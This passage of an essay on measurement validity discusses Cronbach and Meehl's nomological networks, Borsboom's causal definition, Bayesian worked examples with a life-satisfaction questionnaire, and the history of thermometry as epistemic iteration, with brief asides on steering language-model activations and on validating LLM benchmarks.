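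The audit is too small to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two coders then examined 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not be expected to show one. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Whether a paper has a separate section is also partly a matter of layout, since six of the original ten discussed some of their assumptions.

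The recommendation is still sensible. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared. Researchers might have noticed this sooner if the first two studies had stated their assumptions more clearly.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

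An intervention can also have too little effect. In October 2026, Shafran and Geva, in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined why moving a language model's activations in a direction associated with a concept sometimes fails to bring out the concept. They measure the concept by the total probability of words that express it. For a small push, the change in that probability is approximately the product of three factors:

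- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the scores that the model converts into word probabilities.
- **Responsiveness** is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If the probability is p, responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)).
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the scores and whether each word expresses the concept.

Capacity and alignment weight each word by its current probability. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 70%, "green" 20% and "red" 10%, and the concept is "green". Each of the three pushes in the table raises one word's score by 0.5. In the third row, "green" starts with a probability of 0.1%.

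| Push | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Approximate change in P(green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "green" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.08 |
| Raises "blue" | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Raises "green" when it is very unlikely | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | +0.0005 |

The formula guarantees that one low factor limits the effect of a very small push. Shafran and Geva tested whether this also holds for larger pushes, using 50 concepts, four language models and 16,000 passages of text. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept made the concept less likely.

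The same direction can work in one context and fail in another. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by pushes along a direction went to words already among the model's top 2.5%. The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. When the best direction from one passage was used in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second passage's own best direction.

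A network may have and use a property even if an intervention fails, because the researcher may have chosen a passage in which the relevant words were too unlikely. The analysis also measures only which words become more probable, so it is a narrow test for something like belief. A model could become more likely to write "disease" without becoming more confident that the patient has one.

Shafran and Geva's results also show that two probes can be almost equally good at detecting a concept but differ greatly in how well they can change what the model writes. The directions that ordinary linear probes found had only 37.6% more capacity than random ones. Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", which could use only directions with high capacity. Accuracy at detecting concepts fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, but a combined score for bringing out the concept and keeping the text fluent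 improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

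## Can a later success establish an earlier step?

Suppose the psychologist skips the first three tests and starts with the housing lottery. Six months after the draw, the winners score higher on her questionnaire than the losers, as they should if the questionnaire measures life satisfaction. But she hasn't checked whether a single variable lies behind the four answers, or whether that variable is satisfaction or mood. Theorists of validity disagree about how far a result like this can make up for the skipped tests, partly because they mean different things by "valid".

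### Entailment and evidence

One claim entails another if the first can't be true while the second is false. The claim that differences in life satisfaction caused the differences in scores entails that life satisfaction exists and that the scores respond to it. But the psychologist observed only that the winners scored higher. Gratitude to the charity could have produced the same result, so her observation entails neither conclusion.

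To treat the result as proof, she would have to argue that a valid questionnaire would give the winners higher scores, that they did score higher, and that the questionnaire is therefore valid. By the same reasoning, a wet street would prove that it had rained, even if someone had just washed the street. A wet street is still evidence of rain, because streets are wet more often when it has rained. A result supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

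Some earlier steps don't follow even from the causal claim. Even if satisfaction affects all four answers, the answers to items 3 and 4 could also be related for another reason, in which case factorisation fails.

Some of the disagreement about later successes comes from confusing validity with validation, the process of gathering evidence for validity. A result can be excellent evidence of validity without being part of what validity is.

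### A network of laws

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the most influential account of how evidence bears on a psychological measure. It addresses tests that have no adequate criterion (an outcome or measure that researchers accept as the standard). It calls the target property a construct, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

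On their account, a scientist explains what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws may connect constructs with one another, constructs with observations, or observations with one another. Together they form a nomological network. At least some of the laws must involve something observable, or the network would make no testable predictions.

In their main example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If a researcher only wants to predict sweating, that figure is enough. If she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition. She then needs other findings:

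- X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale.
- It correlates at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking.
- Patients with anxiety have higher average scores than patients with depression, who in turn score higher than people without a diagnosis.
- X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, as it should have if it measured ambition.

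By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the researcher can be fairly confident that X measures anxiety if the theory of anxiety explains the correlations she found and doesn't predict any that she looked for but didn't find.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) rejects the idea that one step must be finished before the next begins: "We do not first 'prove' the theory, and then validate the test, nor conversely." A prediction follows from the theory and the interpretation of the test together, so a successful prediction supports both. If the prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be wrong.

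The lottery has the same structure. The psychologist predicts higher scores among the winners because she believes that new homes make people more satisfied and that her questionnaire measures satisfaction. Suppose the winners have a 70% chance of scoring clearly higher if both beliefs are true, and a 10% chance if either is false. The table shows how confident she should be in each belief after the winners score clearly higher, for three starting levels of confidence. It assumes the two beliefs are independent beforehand.

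| Belief about the questionnaire, before | Belief about the homes, before | Both after a success | Both after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.94 | 0.32 and 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 and 0.997 | 0.25 and 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.87 | 0.93 and 0.27 |

A success always raises her confidence in both beliefs. A failure mostly lowers her confidence in whichever belief she had less reason to hold. Cronbach and Meehl write that a theory can be so well confirmed that a failed prediction counts only against the test, and that a test can be so well supported that researchers should revise the theory. They thought most cases in psychology lay between these extremes, where a failure shows that something is wrong but not what.

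This makes another of their remarks too strong. Discussing the Rorschach inkblot test, they say that a single sound finding against a theoretical structure is enough to "wash" it away. If any link in the chain can be at fault, one failure shows that at least one of the beliefs is wrong, but many of the others may still be right.

### Why varied predictions count for more

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions that have little in common, and illustrate this with the Psychopathic Deviate scale of the Minnesota personality inventory. The scale was developed on hospital patients, but later studies found higher scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and people who dropped out of high school. Clinicians who knew the scale could predict these results, though it would be absurd to define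 the trait by something like hunting accidents. Each prediction depended on a different part of the network, so a rival explanation would have to account for all of them.

Their argument is sound but limited, because a description broad enough to fit careless hunters and Broadway actors may fit many other groups too. The predictions are impressive only if the clinicians could also name groups that would not score high. Cronbach and Meehl concede that this network is sketchy, and Borsboom later said that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, defends the original programme but finds that few researchers carry it out. He concludes that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

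Confirmation also depends on already accepting the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the same study can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. A later success therefore can't replace a definition. It can't give certainty either, because on this account researchers adopt a construct without ever demonstrating that it is correct.

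### When a test overrules its criterion

Researchers can nevertheless come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. Psychologists valued Alfred Binet's early intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl point out that without this agreement, psychologists would have dropped the test, as they had already dropped reaction time. By 1955, however, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, a psychologist would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held the child back.

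Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and compare it to the thermometer, which people first checked against their sense of touch. Their account is an early description of what philosophers now call epistemic iteration, the repeated correction of a measure and its theory. In such cases, the earlier step was only a starting point. Binet needed his test to agree somewhat with teachers' judgments to have any reason to think it measured intelligence, but he did not need the teachers to be right about every child.

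The comparison with thermometers makes the intelligence test seem better justified than it is. People came to trust thermometers over touch because different observers got the same readings, melting points barely varied, and a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. Psychologists had no comparable theory of how intelligence produces answers to test questions. A score that is more consistent than teachers' opinions, or a better predictor of exam results, might still be a worse measure of what the teachers were trying to judge.

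### Validity as a causal relation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. Passing tests, matching a network and predicting behaviour are only ways of finding out whether this definition applies, not part of the definition.

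Borsboom (2003) sets out an early version of the argument in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He had recently argued in *Validity and Truth* that nothing forces a choice between theories of measurement, but in the dissertation's preface he says he no longer accepts that paper's conclusion.

Borsboom's case against the network begins with the difference between meaning and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but both refer to Venus. The logical positivists, who wanted science to avoid claims about unobservable things, tried to give theoretical terms meaning through their place in a network, without assuming that the terms referred to anything. Borsboom thinks Cronbach and Meehl inherited this approach. On his reading, they call a test valid if its relations to other tests match the construct's theoretical relations to other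 constructs. These relations could match even if the construct didn't exist.

Suppose the psychologist's theory says that life satisfaction should correlate at 0.3 with income, 0.4 with health and 0.5 with the quality of friendships. If mood happened to have the same three correlations, a questionnaire that measured mood perfectly would match the theory exactly, even though it was measuring mood rather than satisfaction. Testing more correlations would make such a coincidence less likely, but matching them all still wouldn't make the questionnaire a measure of satisfaction.

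Correlation is also too common to be the same thing as measurement. Borsboom argues that if a test measured everything it correlated with, almost every test would measure almost everything to some extent, and all of them would be valid.

These arguments are convincing about what validity is, but his reading of Cronbach and Meehl is a little harsh. They tell researchers to ask which constructs "account for variance in test performance", which sounds much like a question about causes. According to Eronen, psychologists long avoided causal language, largely because of logical positivism, and have only recently begun to discuss measurement in causal terms. Cronbach and Meehl may have meant "account for" causally but been unwilling to say so.

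### Whether and how much

Under the causal definition, a test is either valid or not, regardless of its reliability. If life satisfaction affects the answers to item 4, that item alone is as valid as the whole questionnaire, though much noisier. Borsboom leaves it to the statistical literature to address how well a test measures its attribute.

Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and say researchers should estimate how much of the variation in test scores is due to the construct. In one example, they define creativity as independent of arithmetic knowledge. If scores on a proposed creativity test correlate at 0.40 with such knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40²) has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires inventiveness, they tentatively estimate that creativity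 accounts for at least 36% (0.60²), so its share would lie between 36% and 84%.

Their question is the more useful one if η is the earlier blend, 0.6 times life satisfaction plus 0.8 times mood. Changes in satisfaction and changes in mood both cause changes in the scores, so the questionnaire meets the causal definition as a measure of either one. A user would learn much more from an estimate that satisfaction accounts for 36% of the variation in η and mood for 64% than from the word "valid".

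A defender of the causal definition could require the attribute to be the only systematic cause of the scores. That would exclude the blend, but it would also exclude most psychological tests. Borsboom himself calls this sort of purity a good idea with clear statistical implications, but not a very realistic assumption about test scores.

Under the causal definition, experiments are highly relevant evidence. Borsboom imagines a researcher who is asked to change a Mr Brown's attitude to the United Nations by just enough to raise his expected score on a question from 0.90 to 0.92. A researcher who could do this reliably would have the strongest possible evidence that the procedure was valid, far stronger than a well-fitting model.

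But he refuses to make this kind of control part of the definition of measurement. Some theories hold that general intelligence can't change, and it would be odd if those theories ruled out measuring differences in intelligence between people. Similarly, geologists measure the age of rocks without being able to make any rock older. So the lottery can reveal that the questionnaire is valid, but the questionnaire already was or wasn't valid before anyone drew the lots.

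### Content first

Some researchers in management and marketing, by contrast, hold that construct validity is the same thing as content validity, meaning that the items cover the property as defined. In their view, a measure must have content validity before its predictions can count as valid, so later success cannot make up for items about the wrong thing.

They mainly object to what they call statistical purification, in which researchers drop items that correlate poorly with the rest. If the psychologist drops item 4, "I would not swap my life for a very different one", alpha rises only from 0.83 to 0.84, and she no longer asks whether people would prefer a different life. If her definition of satisfaction includes that preference, she now has a slightly more consistent measure of a narrower property than the one she defined. If researchers do this to many scales, they could accept or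 reject theories because of measures that no longer match their names.

This is a strong argument against choosing items by their correlations, but a scale can predict some outcomes without good content. The Psychopathic Deviate scale, for example, predicted things that nobody could have guessed from reading it. The claim that prediction requires good content is more defensible if it means that a prediction supports an interpretation only when the items suit that interpretation.

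Good content isn't enough to make a test valid either. Cronbach and Meehl describe a mathematics test on which many pupils make mistakes because they misread the questions. Even if an expert approved every question, the scores would still partly reflect reading ability. They also mention a data-interpretation test that was meant to measure reasoning, but whose scores depended heavily on whether people tended to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", whatever the question. Researchers discovered these problems by watching people work and analysing their answers, so in both cases later evidence corrected a judgement about content.

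### Useful without being real

Psychologists have often cited successful prediction as evidence that a property exists. In 1992, Robert McCrae and Oliver John made this argument for the five main personality traits, reasoning that if the traits were fictions, it would be hard to understand how they could explain what happens in people's lives. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation.

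The validity-first approach, a recent alternative in the philosophy of science, rejects the inference. Its defenders point out that people usually call a test valid because it does its job. If a company changes its service in response to a customer survey and its profits rise as the survey's designers promised, the company has what it wanted without needing to know whether each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction. But if people call the survey valid because it was useful, they can't infer from its validity that customer satisfaction exists as a measurable quantity.

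In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select workers for better jobs, because tests should assess people's fitness for the job and not people in general. The court considered whether the tests suited that use. Psychologists who treated such a ruling as evidence about whether intelligence is real would be applying it to a question the court hadn't considered.

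A more radical argument is that measuring something can change it. German foresters developed methods to calculate how much timber a forest would yield, then planted and cut forests to make them easier to count and measure. The methods described the new forests well because the foresters had made the forests fit them. Similarly, if schools taught children to judge their lives by the questionnaire's four statements, the one-factor model might fit better every year because of the questionnaire itself.

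The example shows that a later success may be weak evidence of what existed before anyone measured it. An orderly forest is as real as a wild one, so the example doesn't show that the measured thing is unreal.

Another argument uses an example of Shepard's, in which students who hope to study medicine give up humanities courses for science courses to raise their scores on the medical school admission test, and the test becomes worse at identifying who will do well. If validity were a fixed relation between the scores and a real property, it might seem strange that students could alter it by choosing different courses. But a causal theorist can easily reply that the scores now have an additional cause. Cronbach and Meehl had already discussed coaching in these terms. If coaching improves pupils' thinking in general, scores should rise, but if it improves only their skill at taking tests, a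 rise counts against the test.

The validity-first approach allows for evidence that a property exists. Its defenders want researchers to first collect tests that work for particular purposes, then develop a theory that explains why they work, and accept the theory's unobservable properties only if the theory proves powerful enough. This is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's programme than the talk of reversing the order suggests. In both, a single test's success supports a claim about reality only through a theory that connects it to much else.

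The same choice of framework arises for language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts as a basis for claims that a model can reason: Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, Borsboom's causal account, and an inferential account, which concerns the inferences people draw from scores. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it requires weaker assumptions about what exists than the causal account and explains more about what a capability means than the inferential one.

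That preference makes sense when nobody knows whether "reasoning" names one capability, several or none. A researcher can at least say which task scores should correlate if models can reason, and which changes to a task shouldn't affect those scores. But the network has the same weakness for language models as for questionnaires, because another property, such as familiarity with a type of problem, could fit the same laws. Researchers would still need to look for results that one property would produce and the other wouldn't.

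### Putting numbers on the tests

A calculation with invented probabilities can illustrate how much a later success supports an earlier step. Suppose the psychologist considers three hypotheses: the questionnaire captures the target, life satisfaction; it captures a rival, such as mood; or the answers have no common variable behind them, as when the four judgements merely sustain one another. She starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

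She then estimates how likely each hypothesis makes it that the questionnaire will pass each test.

| Test | Target captured | Rival captured | No common variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Held-out prediction | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Intervention specific to the target | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Unspecific intervention | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The specific intervention could be a housing lottery in which she has confirmed that the winners' mood is no better than the losers'. The unspecific one could be a free holiday, which might improve people's view of their lives but would probably also cheer them up.

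Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after a pass:

P(H | pass) = P(H) × P(pass | H) / P(pass)

For the fit test, the three numerators are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. They add up to 0.69, the overall probability of a pass. The probability that the questionnaire captures its target therefore rises to 0.27 / 0.69, or about 0.39. She starts the next test with the new probabilities.

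| Tests passed | Target captured | Rival captured | No common variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fit | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Fit and held-out prediction | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Fit, held-out prediction and specific intervention | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fit, held-out prediction and unspecific intervention | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Specific intervention only | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

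A good fit makes the target more likely only by making "no common variable" less likely. It makes the rival more likely by the same factor, because a good fit is equally probable under both hypotheses. Even after successful held-out prediction, the questionnaire is still more likely to capture the rival than the target. On these numbers, accurate prediction doesn't establish that the named property is real, as we would expect on the validity-first approach.

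The specific intervention accounts for most of the increase in the target's probability because the target is seven times as likely as the rival to pass it. By itself, it raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.79. The unspecific intervention hardly raises it because the rival would probably have passed too. Both are experiments, but their strength as evidence depends on how much the probability of the result differs between the hypotheses.

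The order of the tests doesn't affect the final figure, because she can multiply the probabilities in any order. She can run the lottery first and check the fit later, and still end up at 0.85 if the questionnaire passes all three.

### Support for a step she skipped

The same numbers show how the lottery bears on the earlier step of finding a common variable. The probability of a common variable, whether target or rival, starts at 0.70. Passing the fit test raises it to 0.91, and passing the specific intervention alone raises it to 0.94. The later success therefore supports the earlier step slightly more than the test designed for that step does.

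The fit test is still useful after the successful lottery, because an earlier step can be wrong even when a later success supports it. If the psychologist ran the test at that point and the model fitted badly, the probability that she had captured her target would fall from 0.79 to 0.57, and the probability that there was no common variable would rise from 0.06 to 0.32.

The support also depends heavily on the figure of 0.05 for the chance of passing the specific intervention with no common variable. A critic could reasonably question this figure, because a new home might improve each of the four judgements separately and so raise the scores without any common cause. If that chance were 0.5, a successful lottery would lower the probability of a common variable from 0.70 to 0.63. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested on untrained networks show that a test can be far easier to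 pass than it looks.

The starting probabilities also matter, and they depend on the items' content. Suppose the four items all asked how people feel today, so the psychologist assigned a probability of only 0.02 to life satisfaction, 0.68 to a rival and 0.30 to no common variable. If the questionnaire then passed the tests of fit, held-out prediction and specific intervention, the probability that it captured satisfaction would still be only 0.19. Those who put content first are right that later successes can't easily make up for unsuitable items. But 0.19 is more than nine times the starting probability, so the successes would be a reason to re-examine what the items measure.

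Borsboom would rightly insist that 0.85 is a degree of confidence, not a degree of validity. The questionnaire either captures life satisfaction or doesn't, and the probabilities describe what the psychologist has reason to believe. So the probability stays below 1 however many tests the questionnaire passes, as long as the rival has some chance of passing each one.

### One fault behind several successes

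The psychologist was justified in multiplying the probabilities only if the results were independent given each hypothesis, meaning that once she knows which hypothesis is true, the result of one test doesn't help her predict the result of another. This assumption can fail even if she does each test properly.

Suppose she repeats the housing lottery in another town and the winners score higher again. If she multiplies by the same figures as before, the probability of having captured the target rises from 0.85 to 0.98. But "rival captured" covers several possibilities, and the rival's 0.1 chance of passing might be an average over them. For example, gratitude might have a tenth of the rival's probability and always pass, while the other rivals never pass. In that case, gratitude is the only rival left after the first success, and it is certain to pass again. The correct probability for the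 target is then 0.81, slightly lower than before the repeat. Cronbach and Meehl's advice to seek varied predictions addresses this problem, because a different intervention might raise satisfaction without giving anyone a reason to be grateful.

An unsound score breaks the assumption more seriously. An assistant who types up the paper questionnaires might know what the psychologist hopes to find and change the answers to match. The scores would then pass the fit test, the held-out test and the lottery whatever the questionnaire measured. Suppose the psychologist starts by giving this tampering a probability of only 0.05 and otherwise keeps the figures in the tables.

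| Tests passed | Probability that the scores are unsound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Fit | 0.07 |
| Fit and held-out prediction | 0.10 |
| Fit, held-out prediction and specific intervention | 0.23 |

Each success makes it more likely that the scores were adjusted, because adjusted scores always pass and unadjusted scores sometimes fail. If the scores were adjusted, the three results are no evidence about life satisfaction, and the probability of having captured it is still 0.30. If they weren't, it is 0.85. Weighting these by the probabilities that the scores were adjusted (0.23) and that they weren't (0.77) gives about 0.73. More tests with the same assistant couldn't correct this, since adjusted scores would pass those too. The psychologist would learn more by having someone who doesn't know which families won type up the original forms again.

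## Can a measure and a theory correct each other over time?

The psychologist treated both her questionnaire and her definition of life satisfaction as fixed in her calculations. Over decades, researchers revise a measure when its results conflict with a theory, and they also use results from the measure to revise the theory. This looks circular, and physicists faced the same problem when they first tried to measure temperature.

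### Thermometers that disagree

Suppose someone fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. She marks each one 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, and divides the space between into equal parts. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100, but not in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

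The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history of such disagreements in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, sets out the problem in four steps:

1. A researcher wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She can't observe X, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of the mercury.
3. To do this, she needs a law that gives X as a function of Y.
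4. To test the law, she would need to know the values of both X and Y, but she has only Y.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and others call it the coordination problem. The psychologist faces it too, where X is life satisfaction, Y is an answer from 1 to 7, and the law is the equation that contains the loadings.

### How physicists built a scale

People first judged temperature by sensation, assuming that whatever feels hotter is hotter. This is often true, but after one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

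The next step was the thermoscope, a tube of fluid without numbers that shows only which of two things is hotter. Its users assumed that whatever makes fluids expand also makes things feel hot. Their evidence was that the instrument mostly agreed with sensation. Once they trusted it, they could use it to correct sensation, because it gave the same reading for the lukewarm water that felt different to each hand. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. Under Chang's principle of respect, a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough, but can overrule it in particular cases.

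Instrument makers needed fixed points, events or places that always have the same temperature, to compare readings from different workshops. Early candidates included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. A thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature without assigning numbers, can test whether such a point is constant.

Even the boiling point of water wasn't a fixed temperature until physicists specified the conditions. It varies with air pressure, so in 1776 a Royal Society committee set out to choose a standard pressure. It also varies with the vessel. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

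Henry Cavendish had recommended solving this by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In 1842, François Marcet confirmed that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water below it was above 105°C. This justified the change, although nobody yet knew all the conditions it depended on. Around 1880, John Aitken discovered that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual condensing point without turning to water. According to NYU's notes on Chang's first chapter, the steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is nearly always dusty.

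With two fixed points, makers could number the scale, but they had to assume that their fluid expanded evenly between those points. De Luc tested this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to be halfway between the two temperatures. His readings, converted to a 100-degree scale, were 48 for mercury, 42 for alcohol and 24 for water, so he chose mercury.

De Luc's test assumed that the heat needed to warm water by one degree is the same at any temperature. If that amount rose steadily with temperature and was 10% greater at boiling than at freezing, the mixture would be at about 51 degrees, not 50. John Dalton argued from his theory of heat that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued from another theory that they must be cooler. Measuring how the amount varied would have required a thermometer they already trusted.

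### Regnault asks for less

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that did not depend on a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree, a requirement Chang calls comparability. The test's only substantial assumption is that an object has one temperature at a time.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
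| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At 350 degrees, the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees, so they can't both be right. When Regnault compared thermometers filled with air at different densities, they stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. He therefore used air for all temperatures above 100°C.

He still used a mercury thermometer to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes outside the heated part of his air thermometers. Chang defends this on the grounds that any error would have been small, since the tubes held little air and mercury is fairly accurate at those temperatures.

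Regnault had good reason to reject mercury, but he hadn't shown that air expands evenly. All air thermometers could share a distortion and still agree with one another, just as two versions of the questionnaire could both measure mood.

### A definition without a substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. He used an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q_1 from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the remaining heat, Q_2, to something cold. In 1854, he defined the two temperatures by

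T_1 / T_2 = Q_1 / Q_2

Nobody can build this engine, because it has to run without friction or any other waste. But an ideal gas would follow the same scale exactly. Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening, which usually cools a real gas a little but would not change the temperature of an ideal one. They used the results to calculate corrections for air thermometers, which were less than half a degree between 0 and 300°C.

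These corrections depend on the temperature that they are supposed to correct. NYU's notes on Chang's fourth chapter show how Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887. They wrote the gas law as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p_0)(T_0/T)³

Here p is the pressure of the gas, v its volume, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. Standard pressure is p_0, the melting point of ice is T_0, and the departure from an ideal gas is φ (phi). A physicist needs φ to find T, but she can't find φ without knowing T.

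She starts by treating the air thermometer as correct. According to this law, a thermometer that keeps air at standard pressure reads about 299.80 when the absolute scale gives 300 degrees above the melting point. If she uses 299.80 to calculate φ and then recalculates the temperature, she gets within 0.0001 degrees of 300. Repeating the calculation changes almost nothing. The initial error has little effect because φ is tiny, so an error of 0.2 degrees in T changes the correction by only 0.00005 degrees.

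But the calculation can settle on a wrong answer. If the constant in φ were twice as large, the same procedure would settle just as quickly on 300.20. Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the error, so physicists had to get the constant from experiments and check that thermometers filled with different gases approached the same value.

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Researchers adopt an imperfect system of knowledge, then use the results it produces to correct it. Each stage should serve their goals, such as consistency and precision, better than the last. They don't have to justify every step before taking it. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes the justification as retrospective, because it comes from the success of the corrections that the earlier standards made possible.

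### Which assumption failed?

At each stage, researchers have to decide what to correct. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. De Luc's prediction for the mixture depended on the mercury expanding evenly, on water needing equal heat for each degree, and on no heat escaping. If the thermometer doesn't read 50, at least one of these assumptions is false, but researchers can't tell which from the reading alone. The same problem arises with Cronbach and Meehl's network for psychological tests.

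Regnault removed as many extra assumptions as he could. He compared thermometers only with other thermometers, so he didn't have to assume anything about how much heat water absorbs. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but it can leave researchers without an answer. If mercury and air thermometers had both passed his test while disagreeing with each other, comparability alone couldn't have decided between them.

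Another solution is to add instruments that depend on different assumptions. Cavendish had worked out the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into a voltage. Granados Mateo recounts that all three kinds of instrument gave about −40°C. If only the thermocouple had disagreed, Pouillet would have had reason to check it first, because a fault in its calibration would not necessarily affect the expansion of air or alcohol.

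Disagreement can also lead to a discovery. An essay on the philosophy blog Elucidations describes how physicists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries measured how flattened the Earth is. One method used the lengths of sections of a meridian, and the other used differences in gravity between latitudes. The results conflicted, and by studying why, researchers found geological anomalies that later helped them understand the Earth's crust and mantle. If they had adjusted one method until it agreed with the other, they might have missed the anomalies.

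The psychologist can use several measures in the same way. If the winners of the housing lottery score no higher than the losers on the questionnaire, but ratings by friends and long interviews both show an improvement, she should suspect the questionnaire. If the ratings and interviews show no improvement either, she should doubt that the homes increased satisfaction. But friends and interviewers might both judge satisfaction by how cheerful someone seems, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

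### Does this work in psychology?

Psychologists seem to need to know what intelligence is to decide whether a test measures it, but they also seem to need such tests to learn what intelligence is. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes psychology's slow progress partly to psychologists' failure to acknowledge this circularity, called the coordination problem.

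Some psychologists try to avoid the circle by defining intelligence as whatever the test measures, which makes every test valid by definition. Others take the theory as given and test the measure against it. The measure can then turn out to be wrong, but its results can't change what psychologists mean by intelligence. Epistemic iteration lets researchers correct both the measure and the theory, so it better describes what they do over decades.

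A psychologist needs to judge her questionnaire and her concept separately. For example, she might find that people's answers about work and about family respond to different events and predict different outcomes. Her questions could then be accurate, but she ought to split her concept in two, because rewriting the questions wouldn't fix the concept.

She also needs a standard of progress, since almost any revision improves something. If her standard is how strongly her items correlate, she can meet it by replacing them with near-paraphrases of one another. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence offers a stricter standard. Roughly, a set of beliefs is better if it explains more of the evidence with fewer assumptions and fewer contradictions. Near-paraphrases would do badly by this standard because they explain little beyond their own agreement. But psychologists rarely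 have detailed explanations to compare.

Thermometry also had advantages that psychology lacks. Nobody has found a situation in which everyone is equally satisfied with life, so the psychologist has no equivalent of the steam point. Her questionnaire may also only rank people, which would make it closer to a thermoscope than to a thermometer.

She can at least try a version of Regnault's test by checking whether irrelevant circumstances change the answers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman cites experiments in which people rated their lives more highly after finding a dime, or when a disabled person was in the room. If these results are right, the same life can get different life satisfaction scores. But Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, note that some replications found most such effects small or non-existent.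 On this test, the scales may be better than their critics suggested.

### The dispute over well-being

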